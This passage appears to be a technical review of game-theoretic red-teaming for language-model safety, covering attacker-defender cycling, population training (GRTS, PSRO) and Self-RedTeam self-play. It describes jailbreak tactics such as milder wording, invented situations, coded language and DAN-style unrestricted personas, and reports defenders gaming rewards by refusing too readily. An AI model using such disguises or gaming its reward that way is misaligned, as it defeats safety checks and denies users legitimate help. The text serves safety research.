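Players trained in alternation can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose an attacker can hide a harmful request in a story or in a foreign language, and a small defender can learn to resist only one disguise at a time. The attacker uses stories until the defender learns to resist them, then switches to foreign languages. The defender learns to resist those but loses its resistance to stories, so the attacker switches back.

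Each new defender stops the latest attack, which looks like progress, but it fails every time against the other disguise. A system that picked one of the two defenders at random for each conversation would fail only half the time against either disguise, and no defender can do better in this example. That is why theorems like the one by Zheng and colleagues concern the average policy. The average can converge while the current attacker and defender keep cycling, so a developer who deploys only the last defender doesn't get the guarantee.

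Their formal game also leaves out the cause of the forgetting, which is that a real language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so improving one reply can make another worse. In the game, the defender has a separate distribution of replies for every possible prompt, and the safest reply to a prompt is the same whatever the attacker does.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. MART's violation rates fell in every round on both fixed test sets, so its defender had no large overall loss of safety across the four rounds. But people wrote the prompts in those sets, and a defender could still forget how to handle the kinds of attack an earlier attacker specialised in. A more direct test would be to save the attacker from each round and run them all against the final defender. None of these three studies includes that test among its main results.

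The methods differ in how much protection they offer. MART continues training the same defender on each new batch of prompts and answers. Deng and colleagues keep all the examples that fooled earlier classifiers and retrain from scratch on the whole collection each round. This is practical for a classifier with half a billion weights but would take a lot of compute for a large chatbot, and it preserves only the attacks that the generator found. Population methods store the old attackers themselves, which can then write new prompts against the current defender.

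## How does a red-teaming game with many attacker policies work?

Ma and colleagues solve their Red Teaming Game with the Gamified Red Teaming Solver (GRTS), which trains each new model against a mixture of stored opponents. As a result, an attacker gains less from repeating one trick, and a defender is less likely to lose its resistance to old attacks.

### A game on two levels

At the lower level of the game, a model writes a single sentence. The state is the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and reinforcement learning adjusts these choices to raise the sentence's total reward. At the upper level, each move is a whole sentence, and the attacker and defender take turns for a fixed number of rounds.

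A toxicity model scores the defender's reply in each round. The attacker's payoff is

$$P = \begin{cases} c & \text{if the reply is toxic,} \\ 0 & \text{if it is neutral,} \\ -d & \text{if it is safe,} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ and $d$ are positive numbers that grow with how toxic or how safe the reply is. The game is zero-sum, and each player's total is the sum over all rounds. Adding up the rounds has an odd consequence. If the three replies in a dialogue are worth −4, −3 and +5 to the attacker, the attacker loses by 2 points, although most developers would count the toxic third reply as a failure of the defender.

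Even a short dialogue has too many possible continuations for a computer to search, so Ma and colleagues treat a complete model as a single move. Three stored attackers and three stored defenders make a table of nine pairings, which lists the attacker's average payoff for each pairing. In this smaller game, called the *meta-game*, each side chooses a mixture, meaning the probability of picking each of its stored models.

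### Why a mixture can beat any single defender

Suppose two attackers, A1 and A2, have these success rates against two defenders, D1 and D2:

| | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If the attacking side uses A1 with probability $p$, it succeeds against D1 at a rate of $0.1p + 0.6(1-p)$ and against D2 at a rate of $0.5p + 0.2(1-p)$. Both rates equal 0.35 at $p = 0.5$. By the same calculation, if the defending side uses D1 with probability 0.375, A1 and A2 each succeed at a rate of 0.35. Neither side can improve on 0.35 by changing only its own mixture, so these mixtures are a Nash equilibrium, and 0.35 is the game's value.

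Either defender alone does worse. D1 fails 60% of the time against A2, and D2 fails 50% of the time against A1.

*Exploitability* measures how far a pair of mixtures is from equilibrium:

$$\text{Expl}(\sigma) = \sum_{i}\Big(\max_{\sigma_i'} U_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - U_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i})\Big).$$

The sum covers the two sides, $\sigma_i$ is side $i$'s mixture, $\sigma_{-i}$ is its opponent's, and $U_i$ is side $i$'s expected payoff. When A1 plays D1, the attack success rate is 0.1. The attacking side could raise it to 0.6 by switching to A2, a gain of 0.5. The defending side would gain nothing by switching to D2, which would raise the success rate to 0.5. The exploitability of this pair is therefore 0.5, while the equilibrium mixtures have an exploitability of zero.

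Training each side only against its latest opponent never reaches those mixtures, because the best replies form a cycle. A2 is the best reply to D1, D2 to A2, A1 to D2, and D1 to A1.

### How GRTS builds its population

GRTS repeats the following steps for both sides:

1. Start with one attacker, fine-tuned on human red-teaming data, and one defender, an ordinary chat model.
2. Draw opponents from the other side's current mixture.
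3. Train a new model against them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, while the opponents' weights stay fixed. The new model is an approximate best reply to the mixture.
4. Add it to the population.
5. Play the new pairings and fill in the missing entries of the payoff table.
6. Solve the table for new mixtures and go back to step 2.

In the invented example, the populations start as A1 and D1. The attacking side adds A2, its best reply to D1. The defending side adds nothing, because D1 is already its best reply to A1. In the solution to the enlarged table, the attacker always plays A2, so the defending side adds D2 in the next iteration. Solving the full table then gives the equilibrium mixtures. For larger tables, a computer can find the mixtures by linear programming. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) explains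 this method and uses the same loop outside safety training.

This loop comes from the *double oracle* algorithm, which adds exact best replies to a growing table. An "oracle" here is any procedure that returns a reply to the opponent's mixture. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact replies with policies trained by reinforcement learning and called the result *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). Several older methods are special cases of PSRO that differ only in the mixture. Fictitious play gives equal weight to all stored opponents, and double oracle uses the table's equilibrium.

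Lanctot and colleagues also noted that the equilibrium mixture can give some stored policies zero probability, so new models never practise against them and may handle them badly. They therefore gave every stored policy a minimum probability.

GRTS adds a reward for variety to the best-reply step:

$$\text{BR}(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\tilde\pi}\Big[U_i(\tilde\pi, \pi_{-i}) + \tau_t\, f(\Pi_i \cup \{\tilde\pi\})\Big], \qquad f(\Pi) = \sum_{j,k} D(\zeta_j, \zeta_k).$$

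Here $\pi_{-i}$ is the opponent, $\Pi_i$ is the side's current population, $\zeta_j$ is a list of numbers representing what policy $j$ tends to write, and $D$ is the distance between two such lists. A new attacker can earn reward by succeeding or by writing differently from the stored attackers. The parameter $\tau_t$ sets how much these two count relative to each other.

Ma and colleagues call this diversity in meaning, but the score they describe for their experiments compares short word sequences, so a reworded attack can count as a new one. Their pseudocode also returns the similarity between two sentences as the diversity score, presumably by mistake, since this would reward repetition.

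### What the population learned

The attackers, defenders and toxicity model all started from stablelm-alpaca-3b, a chat model with 3 billion weights. Training ran on eight Nvidia A100 chips. Each dialogue had three rounds. The prompt in round 1 came from a human-written dataset, and the attacker wrote the prompts in the other two.

Over 15 iterations, measured exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 on the scale of the toxicity scores. The attack success rate on the human-written prompts fell from 52% to 1%. The final attackers succeeded about 10% of the time against the final defenders. Training raised the attacker's success rate against an untrained defender from 40% to 70%.

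Ma and colleagues compared these players with an attacker and a defender that had each trained against one fixed opponent. A positive average toxicity score means that the attacker won:

| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against a fixed defender | The same fixed defender | +10.02 |
| Trained against a fixed defender | From the population | −6.90 |
| The same fixed attacker | Trained against a fixed attacker | −9.65 |
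| From the population | Trained against a fixed attacker | +7.43 |

Both players trained against a fixed opponent did well against that opponent but lost to one from the population. The comparison is uneven because the population had far more training. Each best reply took about 20,000 dialogues, so 15 iterations for two sides took about 600,000, while each player in the fixed-opponent runs had only about 20,000. An attacker trained for as long as the population against a wide range of fixed defenders might also have done better.

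The population's attacks stayed more varied than those of the attacker with a fixed opponent. Its members also specialised, with violence accounting for 26% of one attacker's prompts and 1% of another's. A population can therefore cover many topics even when each member is fairly narrow.

The attacker from iteration 12 also worked against larger open models. In round 3 it succeeded 56% of the time against OpenChat-3.5, compared with 28% for the fine-tuned starting attacker and 19% for the one trained against a fixed defender. Against Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, the figures were 13%, 0% and 3%. The attacker from iteration 5 was much less effective, and did worse than the starting attacker against the model Zephyr (23% against 31%). Ma and colleagues chose which members of the population to test, so the best results don't describe the whole population.

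A more serious problem is that the toxicity model used in training also scored these tests, and some of its scores were strange. When an attacker asked ChatGPT for news headlines about Donald Trump, the reply included a bland one about a trade deal with China. The toxicity model scored it 15, which the researchers label "highly harmful", while Perspective API, a widely used online detector, did not flag it. An attacker could raise its measured success rate by asking for political headlines, and it's unclear how much of the success against other models came from such false positives.

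Training with many opponents did not make up for a bad toxicity model. When Ma and colleagues used one trained on 30,000 examples instead of 300,000, training became unstable and the mode collapse was much worse.

### Longer dialogues and lost helpfulness

Safety training often makes a model less helpful, a loss known as the *alignment tax*. To see whether longer dialogues reduce it, Ma and colleagues trained with one to five rounds per dialogue, keeping the total at about 60,000 rounds. They measured helpfulness by using a reward model to score the defender's answers to ordinary requests. Training with three to five rounds gave a better combination of safety and helpfulness than training with one or two. They attribute this to the greater variety of longer conversations.

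However, the attacker also writes a larger share of the prompts in longer dialogues. The prompt in round 1 always comes from the dataset, so the one-round version has no learning attacker, while the attacker writes half the prompts in two-round dialogues and 80% in five-round ones. The benefit could come from those extra attacks rather than from conversational depth.

During training, the defender often earned high rewards by opening with "As an AI Language Model" and declining to answer. The researchers tried to filter out refusals with a list of phrases, but the defender refused in many other ways. Their helpfulness test used ordinary instructions, which rarely resemble attacks, so it is a weak measure of over-refusal. Attack success may therefore have fallen to 1% partly because the defender refuses too readily.

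### Is the game shaped like a spinning top?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that games such as Go and StarCraft share a geometry shaped like a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. There are few such cycles among the very worst and very best strategies, and enormous numbers in between. The paper proves that noughts and crosses contains a cycle of at least 47 strategies, and Go one of at least $2^{1000}$.

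The width matters because a learner can get stuck cycling through the same strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues studied a simplified version of these games, made of layers in which every strategy beats every strategy in the layers below. They showed that a form of fictitious play escapes these cycles if its population is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies. A wider game may therefore need a larger population. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) tested this relationship on records of real games and found that the smallest population that works does not always match the widest part of the game.

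Ma and colleagues observed that the variance of payoffs in their game rose and then fell during training. They interpreted this as a sign of a spinning-top structure, and as confirmation that red teaming needs a population. The evidence is weak, because variance measures how much results differ, not whether strategies beat each other in a circle. Even if skill alone decided every contest, variance would rise while some models were well ahead of others and fall once the two sides were closely matched. Czarnecki and colleagues looked for circles more directly, by grouping strategies according to which ones beat which.

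The attack success rates even suggest that a mixture may add little. Later attackers generally did better across the range of defenders, and later defenders did better across the range of attackers. If this were true without exception, the last attacker and last defender would form an equilibrium of the table, and a mixture would add nothing. A better test would compare the final mixture of defenders with the best single defender, each against the stored attacker that succeeds most often against it. In the invented example, the mixture has a large advantage, at 0.35 against 0.5 for the best single defender.

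### Does GRTS reach an equilibrium?

Ma and colleagues state that GRTS converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Their proof uses a theorem about *generalised weakened fictitious play*, in which each player keeps a running average of its replies. The theorem allows imperfect replies only if their shortfall from the best possible reply shrinks to zero. The diversity weight $\tau_t$ must also shrink to zero, because otherwise the attacker keeps giving up some success for novelty.

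The experiments don't clearly meet either condition. PPO improves a model in small steps, so it may stop at a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different one would do much better. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) warns that this kind of training needs a lot of data and doesn't guarantee good replies. Ma and colleagues also used a KL penalty, which makes very different policies harder to reach. Their published training settings include no schedule for reducing the diversity weight.

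Weak replies also make the measured exploitability too small. If A1 is playing D1 in the invented game, and training finds an attacker with a success rate of 0.3 instead of A2's 0.6, the measured exploitability is 0.2 when the true figure is 0.5. The fall from 6.2 to 0.8 could therefore mean that the players were approaching equilibrium, or that PPO was finding it harder to improve on them. The pseudocode for measuring exploitability adds another complication by giving all stored policies equal weight, whereas GRTS is supposed to output the mixture that solves the table.

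Perfect replies would guarantee eventual convergence, but Lanctot and colleagues point out that double oracle may have to add every possible strategy first. In rock-paper-scissors it has to add all three, and language models have far more strategies than any population could hold. The theory behind PSRO also centres on two-player zero-sum games, and *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that PSRO's guarantees don't extend beyond them.

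### The cost of keeping many models

After 15 iterations, each side has 16 models, so there are 256 pairings to evaluate. According to *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026), playing out these games takes the largest share of PSRO's computation. Training the replies also takes a lot of computation. In *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021) reduced the training needed by training against only the opponent's newest policy and reusing what earlier rounds had learned about the others. They got equally good or better solutions with much less simulated play, but their experiments didn't use language models.

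Ma and colleagues trained with LoRA, which leaves the original model frozen and learns a small set of additional weights called an *adapter*. A developer can therefore store one 3-billion-weight base model and sixteen adapters, rather than sixteen complete models with 48 billion weights in total.

Using a mixture of defenders is more awkward because the developer has to assign each conversation to a defender at random, test every defender for safety and helpfulness, and accept that the same request may get different treatment on different days. An attacker can also exploit the randomness by starting new conversations. If D1 handles 37.5% of conversations and a prompt always defeats D1 but never D2, someone who tries the prompt in five new conversations has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The payoff table doesn't reflect this risk because it shows average success per conversation.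 Deploying only the strongest defender avoids these difficulties but gives up the mixture's protection.

### Populations in recent safety training

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) train a population of four attackers and four defenders but deploy only one defender. Each attacker and defender is an adapter on the same frozen model, and each adapter adds about 0.1% to the model's weights. They developed the method mainly to detect security flaws in code, then applied it to jailbreaks, where the attacker rewrites harmful requests and the defender is a guard that protects a separate chatbot.

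Each attacker faces all four defenders as a committee, and its reward depends partly on how confidently the defenders reach the correct judgment. The method compares each model's reward with that of another model on the same side that faced the same request and opponents, so a model doesn't get credit merely for drawing an easy case. Every 50 rounds, a tournament removes one of the weaker models, based on both results and diversity, and replaces it with an altered copy of a survivor or a blend of two survivors.

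With a training budget equal to that of a single attacker and defender, the population produced a better guard:

| Guard | Attack success rate | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| Trained as a single pair | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Population, without matched comparisons | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Population, with matched comparisons | 4.6% | 3.8% |

The judge in this test was different from the classifier used in training, and a second judge ranked the guards in the same order. The test is better evidence for training with populations than the original GRTS experiments, because it holds the training budget equal and checks for over-refusal. But it covers only a small guard model and four models per side. Pahwa and colleagues also don't solve for an equilibrium mixture, so the improvement shows that training against varied opponents can help even if the deployed model has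 none of the theory's guarantees.

A single defender that keeps learning puts some of the same pressure on the attacker, but perhaps not enough. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared attackers facing a frozen defender with attackers facing one that learned. By iteration 12, a measure of retained diversity was 0.496 with the frozen defender and 0.891 with the learning one. Over the full 24 iterations, however, the defender's updates only delayed the loss of diversity. Even after the defender had updated, attacks that resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so attackers still benefited from repeating what had worked.

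*DACE* (2026) is designed to get some of the benefits of a population with one attacker and one defender. It rewards the attacker for using varied strategies and trains the defender partly on a pool of past attacks, which takes fewer resources than keeping the old attackers.

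## How can one model be trained as both attacker and defender?

Self-RedTeam trains a single model instead of a population. Liu and colleagues have the model write attacks under one instruction and answer them under another. Every update changes both roles, so the attacker always faces the newest defender. They also wanted to see whether a model could find and repair its own blind spots this way, instead of adapting to one outside attacker's typical attacks.

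### A round of Self-RedTeam

Each round starts with a seed prompt from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests. The attacker reasons in private about how to make a harmful seed look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious, then writes the new prompt. The defender sees only that prompt and also reasons in private before replying.

WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, supplies the three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Its input excludes both players' reasoning.

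In one published sample, the seed was about exploiting vulnerable people for money. The attacker planned to add a specific setting, and wrote a prompt requesting a fraud scheme aimed at people who had lost their jobs. The defender reasoned that real employers don't ask applicants to invest money, and replied with the warning signs of such a scam.

Half of the prompts go to the defender without the attacker rewriting them, so the defender still trains on plain requests as well as disguised ones.

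### What each outcome is worth

The defender's reward from the game has two parts. It gains $r_{\text{harm}}$ if its reply is harmless and loses the same amount if the reply is harmful. It also gains $r_{\text{refusal}}$ for refusing a harmful prompt or not refusing a harmless one, and loses that amount for the opposite. The attacker gets the same numbers with the signs reversed. With both sizes set to 1, the main outcomes are:

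| Prompt | Reply | Harm part | Refusal part | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The second row covers replies that redirect a harmful request without refusing it. The warning about job scams may be an example. Liu and colleagues call it a helpful refusal, and if WildGuard also classified it as a refusal, the defender earned 2. If WildGuard classified it as a safe answer that didn't refuse, the defender earned 0, the same as for refusing a harmless request. Many people would prefer the warning to a bare refusal, but this scheme can never give it a higher reward.

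The defender therefore does best to refuse a clearly harmful prompt. For a doubtful prompt, suppose WildGuard will label it harmful with probability $p$. A refusal earns an average reward of $2p$, while a careful answer, which helps only with the innocent reading of the prompt, earns $2(1-p)$. Full compliance earns $2-4p$ if the response is harmful whenever the prompt is, so it never beats the careful answer. The defender should answer carefully when $p$ is below one half and refuse when it is above.

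A designer who wanted more redirection could make the refusal part of the reward smaller. A redirection earns $r_{\text{harm}} - r_{\text{refusal}}$, so if $r_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 and $r_{\text{refusal}}$ is 0.5, a redirection earns 0.5 and a refusal earns 1.5. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* gives refusals and safe redirections the same score, so its scale doesn't favor refusals.

The table also shows why harmless seeds are needed. If every prompt were harmful, a defender that refused everything would earn the maximum reward of 2 each time and have nothing more to learn. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, refusing everything earns an average of 1, compared with 2 for refusing only the harmful ones.

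### Keeping the attacker honest

A player earns the format bonus if a program can separate the player's reasoning from its public text. The attacker earns the faithfulness bonus if WildGuard gives its rewritten prompt the same label as the seed. A player that fails either test receives a penalty the same size as the bonus.

The faithfulness test is loose. A request about fraud that becomes a request about weapons still counts as faithful because both are harmful. But the test does stop the attacker from turning all its seeds into harmful requests, or all into harmless ones.

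The attacker also has to disguise a harmful prompt well enough to get it past the defender, while the judge, WildGuard, still detects the harm. If WildGuard classifies the prompt as harmless, the attacker loses its faithfulness bonus. The defender then earns 0 whether it refuses or complies, even if WildGuard classifies its reply as harmful. These rounds give the defender no incentive to refuse, so the game can teach it to resist only the disguises that WildGuard already recognises.

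### From two rewards to one update

Liu and colleagues use REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient method that needs no separate model to predict rewards. For role $P$ (attacker or defender), the advantage of the token at position $t$ is

$$A_{P,t} = R_P - \beta \sum_{i=t}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(i), \qquad \hat{A}_{P,t} = \frac{A_{P,t} - \operatorname{mean}(A_P)}{\operatorname{std}(A_P) + \delta}.$$

$R_P$ is the player's total reward for the round. The sum is the KL penalty on the rest of the player's text, measured against the original model with $\beta = 0.01$. The second formula normalises the advantage by subtracting the average for that role in the batch and dividing by the standard deviation. The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero.

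Normalising each role separately matters most when one role is winning. Take four rounds early in training, and ignore the KL penalty and the bonuses. The defender complies harmfully in three and redirects safely in the fourth:

| Text | Reward | Advantage, roles pooled | Advantage, roles separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's three failures | −2 | −1.15 | −0.58 |
| Defender's safe redirection | 0 | 0 | +1.73 |
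| Attacker's three successes | +2 | +1.15 | +0.58 |
| Attacker's one failure | 0 | 0 | −1.73 |

When rewards are averaged across both roles, the defender's best reply is not reinforced, because its reward of 0 happens to equal the overall average. That same reply is reinforced more than any other in the batch if each role has its own average. Liu and colleagues found that normalising the roles separately was particularly important for good performance. SPIRAL used a similar correction in its board and card games.

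Later in training, normalisation discourages redirection. If the defender earns 2 in nine rounds out of ten and 0 for a redirection in the tenth, the average reward is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6. The redirection then gets an advantage of −3, so the update makes it less likely.

The text from both roles goes into a single loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(P,t)}\left[\min\left(\rho_{P,t}\,\hat{A}_{P,t},\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{P,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_{P,t}\right)\right].$$

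$\rho_{P,t}$ is the same ratio of new to old probability as in SPAG, computed for each token. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by a proportion $\epsilon$ in the favoured direction. The updated model then plays both roles in the next batch.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) reports that when the attacker and defender share weights, their updates conflict. The training procedure also doesn't guarantee that play will reach an equilibrium, which is a condition of Liu and colleagues' theorem about safe replies.

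*Be Your Own Red Teamer* adds a memory to self-play by storing rounds in which a player did badly and replaying them.

### Adding ordinary conversation

The game rewards safe replies and appropriate refusals, but it doesn't reward answers for being well written or informative. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed in 30,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following. Half of the prompts were harmless requests from WildJailbreak, and half came from HelpSteer3, a dataset of general requests.

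The model being trained wrote the answers in these examples itself, before any self-play. The researchers then asked it to imagine how it might have reached each answer, and it wrote the reasoning. These examples can't make the model better at conversation than it already was, but they help it keep that ability.

### Does self-play beat training on fixed prompts?

The experiments covered five models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (2024) with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (2024), and an "abliterated" copy of the Llama model, modified to remove its safety training. Self-play used 26,000 seeds, half of them harmful. The main control was defender-only training, in which the model learns by reinforcement from a fixed set of prompts and never plays the attacker.

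The most demanding test used WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, which are harmful requests disguised with tactics that real users have tried on chatbots. On Qwen2.5-14B, self-play with instruction data lowered the attack success rate from 74.2% to 37.2%, while defender-only training with the same added data lowered it only to 50.5%. More than a third of the attacks still succeeded after self-play.

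An earlier version of the paper, with somewhat different figures, shows the same ordering on all five models. Both kinds of training in this table include the instruction data:

| Model | Before training | Defender only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 64.3% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.8% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 54.7% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 19.2% |
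| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% |

The last figure is an average over eight trained copies, with a reported spread of about 8 points either way. A gap of 7 to 9 points on any one model could therefore be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why self-play did better on all five.

The earlier version's abstract reports a 65.5% improvement on this test. That figure compares 24.0% with the 69.5% that defender-only training reached *without* instruction data. The reduction is 44% relative to the matching control in the table.

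Self-play's advantage was much smaller on attacks from other sources. The earlier version also tested the models on HarmBench, which includes attacks other researchers had generated against other models, and on DAN, a set of prompts that tell a model to adopt an unrestricted persona. On each of these, self-play did better than the matching control on three models and worse on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with every difference under 6 points. The advantage may be larger on WildJailbreak because its test prompts are rewritten versions of plain requests, and Self-RedTeam's attacker also rewrites plain requests from that collection. All three tests use prompts that predate the defender, and attackers that adapt to the defender are harder to resist.

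Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with two defences that alter a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. On Llama-3.1-8B, 13.8% of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against latent adversarial training, compared with 19.2% against self-play with instruction data. But the model trained with latent adversarial training answered only 0.4% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, which are handwritten to sound unsafe, while the self-play model answered 94.8%. The other defence, called circuit breakers, preserved conversational ability better than self-play, but 31.2% of the attacks succeeded against it, and it had practically no effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

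### What hidden reasoning changes

Hidden reasoning greatly reduced over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. After self-play without it, the model answered 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble attacks. It answered 85.2% with hidden reasoning and 93.6% with both hidden reasoning and instruction data.

In the earlier version's results, the Llama model without reasoning answered 98.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts but only 45.2% of the disguised harmless ones, so XSTest, the easier test, would have missed the problem. The model also complied with just 0.9% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts. It had apparently learned to refuse prompts because they were disguised, which makes a model look extremely safe unless it is also tested on harmless prompts in the same style. Reasoning may help because the defender can work out what a prompt is asking for before answering or refusing.

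The Qwen models had little over-refusal to correct. In the earlier version, Qwen2.5-14B answered 96.0% of the disguised harmless prompts after self-play without reasoning and 95.2% after self-play with reasoning.

These models started as ordinary chat models and had to learn the reasoning format during the game, so their results may not show what hidden reasoning can do in a more capable model. *GPT-Red* instead starts both players from models already strong at written reasoning.

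### The price in helpfulness and time

The instruction data made Qwen2.5-14B less safe but much better at conversation. Without the data, self-play reduced the attack rate to 27.2%, ten points lower than with the data, but the model's AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 36.91% to 20.99%. AlpacaEval uses a language model as a judge to compare answers with those of a stronger model, and corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

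The reasoning format probably caused more of this loss than the contest did. In the earlier version's results for Qwen2.5-14B, self-play without reasoning kept the win rate at 36.02, while defender-only training, which involves no contest, lowered it to 26.39. Answer lengths on AlpacaEval also support this explanation. The abliterated Llama model's answers shrank to about a quarter of their original length after either self-play with reasoning or defender-only training, but by only 11% after self-play without reasoning.

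The full method may therefore be more elaborate than Qwen2.5-14B needs. Self-play without either reasoning or instruction data left an attack rate of 30.8%, lower than the full method's 37.2%. This simpler version also did better on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or keyword. It followed 79.9% of these prompts correctly, compared with 74.3% for the full method and 80.4% for the original model.

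Llama-3.1-8B lost conversational quality even with the instruction data. In the comparison with other defences, its win rate fell from 24.74 to 22.04 and its IFEval score from 77.3% to 69.3%. Factual knowledge declined much less. Llama's score on MMLU, a test made up of exam questions, went from 68.0% to 67.6%, and Qwen2.5-14B's did not change.

Self-play also takes 44 to 48% longer than defender-only training, according to Liu and colleagues. A run on Llama-3.1-8B took 2 hours and 43 minutes instead of 1 hour and 51 minutes. The extra time is roughly proportional to the extra text. For every 100 prompts the defender answers, the attacker has rewritten 50, so the model learns from 150 pieces of text instead of 100. Self-play needs no additional GPU memory.

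With the instruction data included, the difference is smaller. Self-play took 15% longer than defender-only training on Qwen2.5-7B and slightly less time on Llama.

### Does a moving defender keep the attacks varied?

To see how a learning defender affects the attacker, Liu and colleagues trained another attacker against a fixed defender. They collected about 250 attacks from each attacker late in training, starting from the same seeds, and used GPT-4o to assign each attack to one of 35 known tactics.

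The attacker with the fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, wrapping the request in a detailed situation. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%:

| Tactic in self-play | Share of attacks |
|---|---|
| Playing down the request with milder wording | 29.8% |
| Wrapping it in a detailed situation | 27.6% |
| Implying the harm without stating it | 24.4% |
| Giving it a moral justification | 10.7% |
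| Using false names or coded language | 6.7% |

The researchers summarised each distribution by its entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of tactic $i$. They converted this to an effective number of tactics, $2^H$, which is 4 when four tactics are equally common. The effective number was 4.6 for the self-play attacker and 1.9 for the other attacker. Self-play had nearly the same entropy without instruction data as with it (2.08 against 2.20), so the added data can't explain the difference between the two attackers.

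This is good evidence that a defender that keeps changing slows the mode collapse that Perez and colleagues and Ma and colleagues found in attackers with a fixed target. The range of attacks is still limited. Of the 35 tactics, the five in the table make up about 99% of the self-play attacks.

Self-play seems to preserve variety in attacks more than increase it. Liu and colleagues report that attacks from self-play were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those from an attacker trained alone. On a similar measure, they were only about 4% more diverse than the untrained model's attacks.

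The evidence that the attacks are new is weaker. Liu and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. The untrained model's perplexity was 8.62 on its own attacks, 20.00 on attacks from self-play, and 24.74 on attacks from self-play with instruction data. But a model's own writing is usually easy for it to predict, and clumsy text raises perplexity just as inventive text does. The paper's main discussion also attributes the 8.62 to the attacker trained against a fixed defender, but the appendix shows it belongs to the untrained model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a learning defender leads to more novel attacks than a fixed one.

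The attacker with the fixed defender also became less faithful to its seeds. In the earlier version's experiments, only about half of its rewritten prompts kept the seed's label. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless seeds, an attacker that ignored the seed and always wrote the same kind of prompt would match that rate. It often wrote about disinformation campaigns, whatever the seed's topic.

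Hidden reasoning also made the attacks on the abliterated Llama model 45.3% more diverse in meaning than self-play without it. But more varied attacks did not lead to a much stronger defender on Qwen2.5-14B, where hidden reasoning lowered the attack rate only from 30.8% to 27.2% when neither version had instruction data.

### When the attacker refuses to attack

Sharing weights with the defender sometimes made the attacker refuse to write the attack. When Liu and colleagues sampled the attacker's output during training, Llama-3.1-8B had refused in 25.3% of cases, the abliterated copy in 7.2%, and the three Qwen models in about 0.1% or less.

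Liu and colleagues blame Llama's existing tendency to refuse too much, and suggest that the abliterated copy's lower refusal rate shows that training partly corrected this tendency. The comparison can't show that, because the two models differed before training began. The abliterated copy started with its safety training removed, so it probably learned many of its refusals as defender and carried them over to the attacker's role.

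Such refusals might make the finished model harder to misuse as an attack writer, but during training they leave the defender with fewer real attacks to learn from. Llama's defender still improved a great deal on the fixed tests, so the loss was evidently tolerable there. A model that started with a stronger habit of refusing might write hardly any attacks.

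## What would reaching equilibrium guarantee?

Liu and colleagues prove that if their game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt. They give this as a reason to train the attacker and defender together. However, the proof is for a simpler game than the one they train on, and some equilibria of that simpler game include defenders nobody would want to deploy.

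### Theorem 1 and its proof

In the simplified game, the attacker sends one prompt $x$, the defender gives one reply $y$, and a reward model scores the pair with a number $r(x,y)$ between −1 and 1. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one. If $\mu$ is the attacker's policy and $\nu$ the defender's, the defender's expected reward is

$$V(\mu,\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim\nu(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

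The theorem makes three assumptions about the scores:

- An unsafe reply scores −1.
- A safe reply scores at least 0.
- A plain refusal scores exactly 0, whatever the prompt.

Liu and colleagues defend the last assumption by pointing out that most reward models used in safety training rate helpfulness as well as harm, so a refusal is rated safe but unhelpful.

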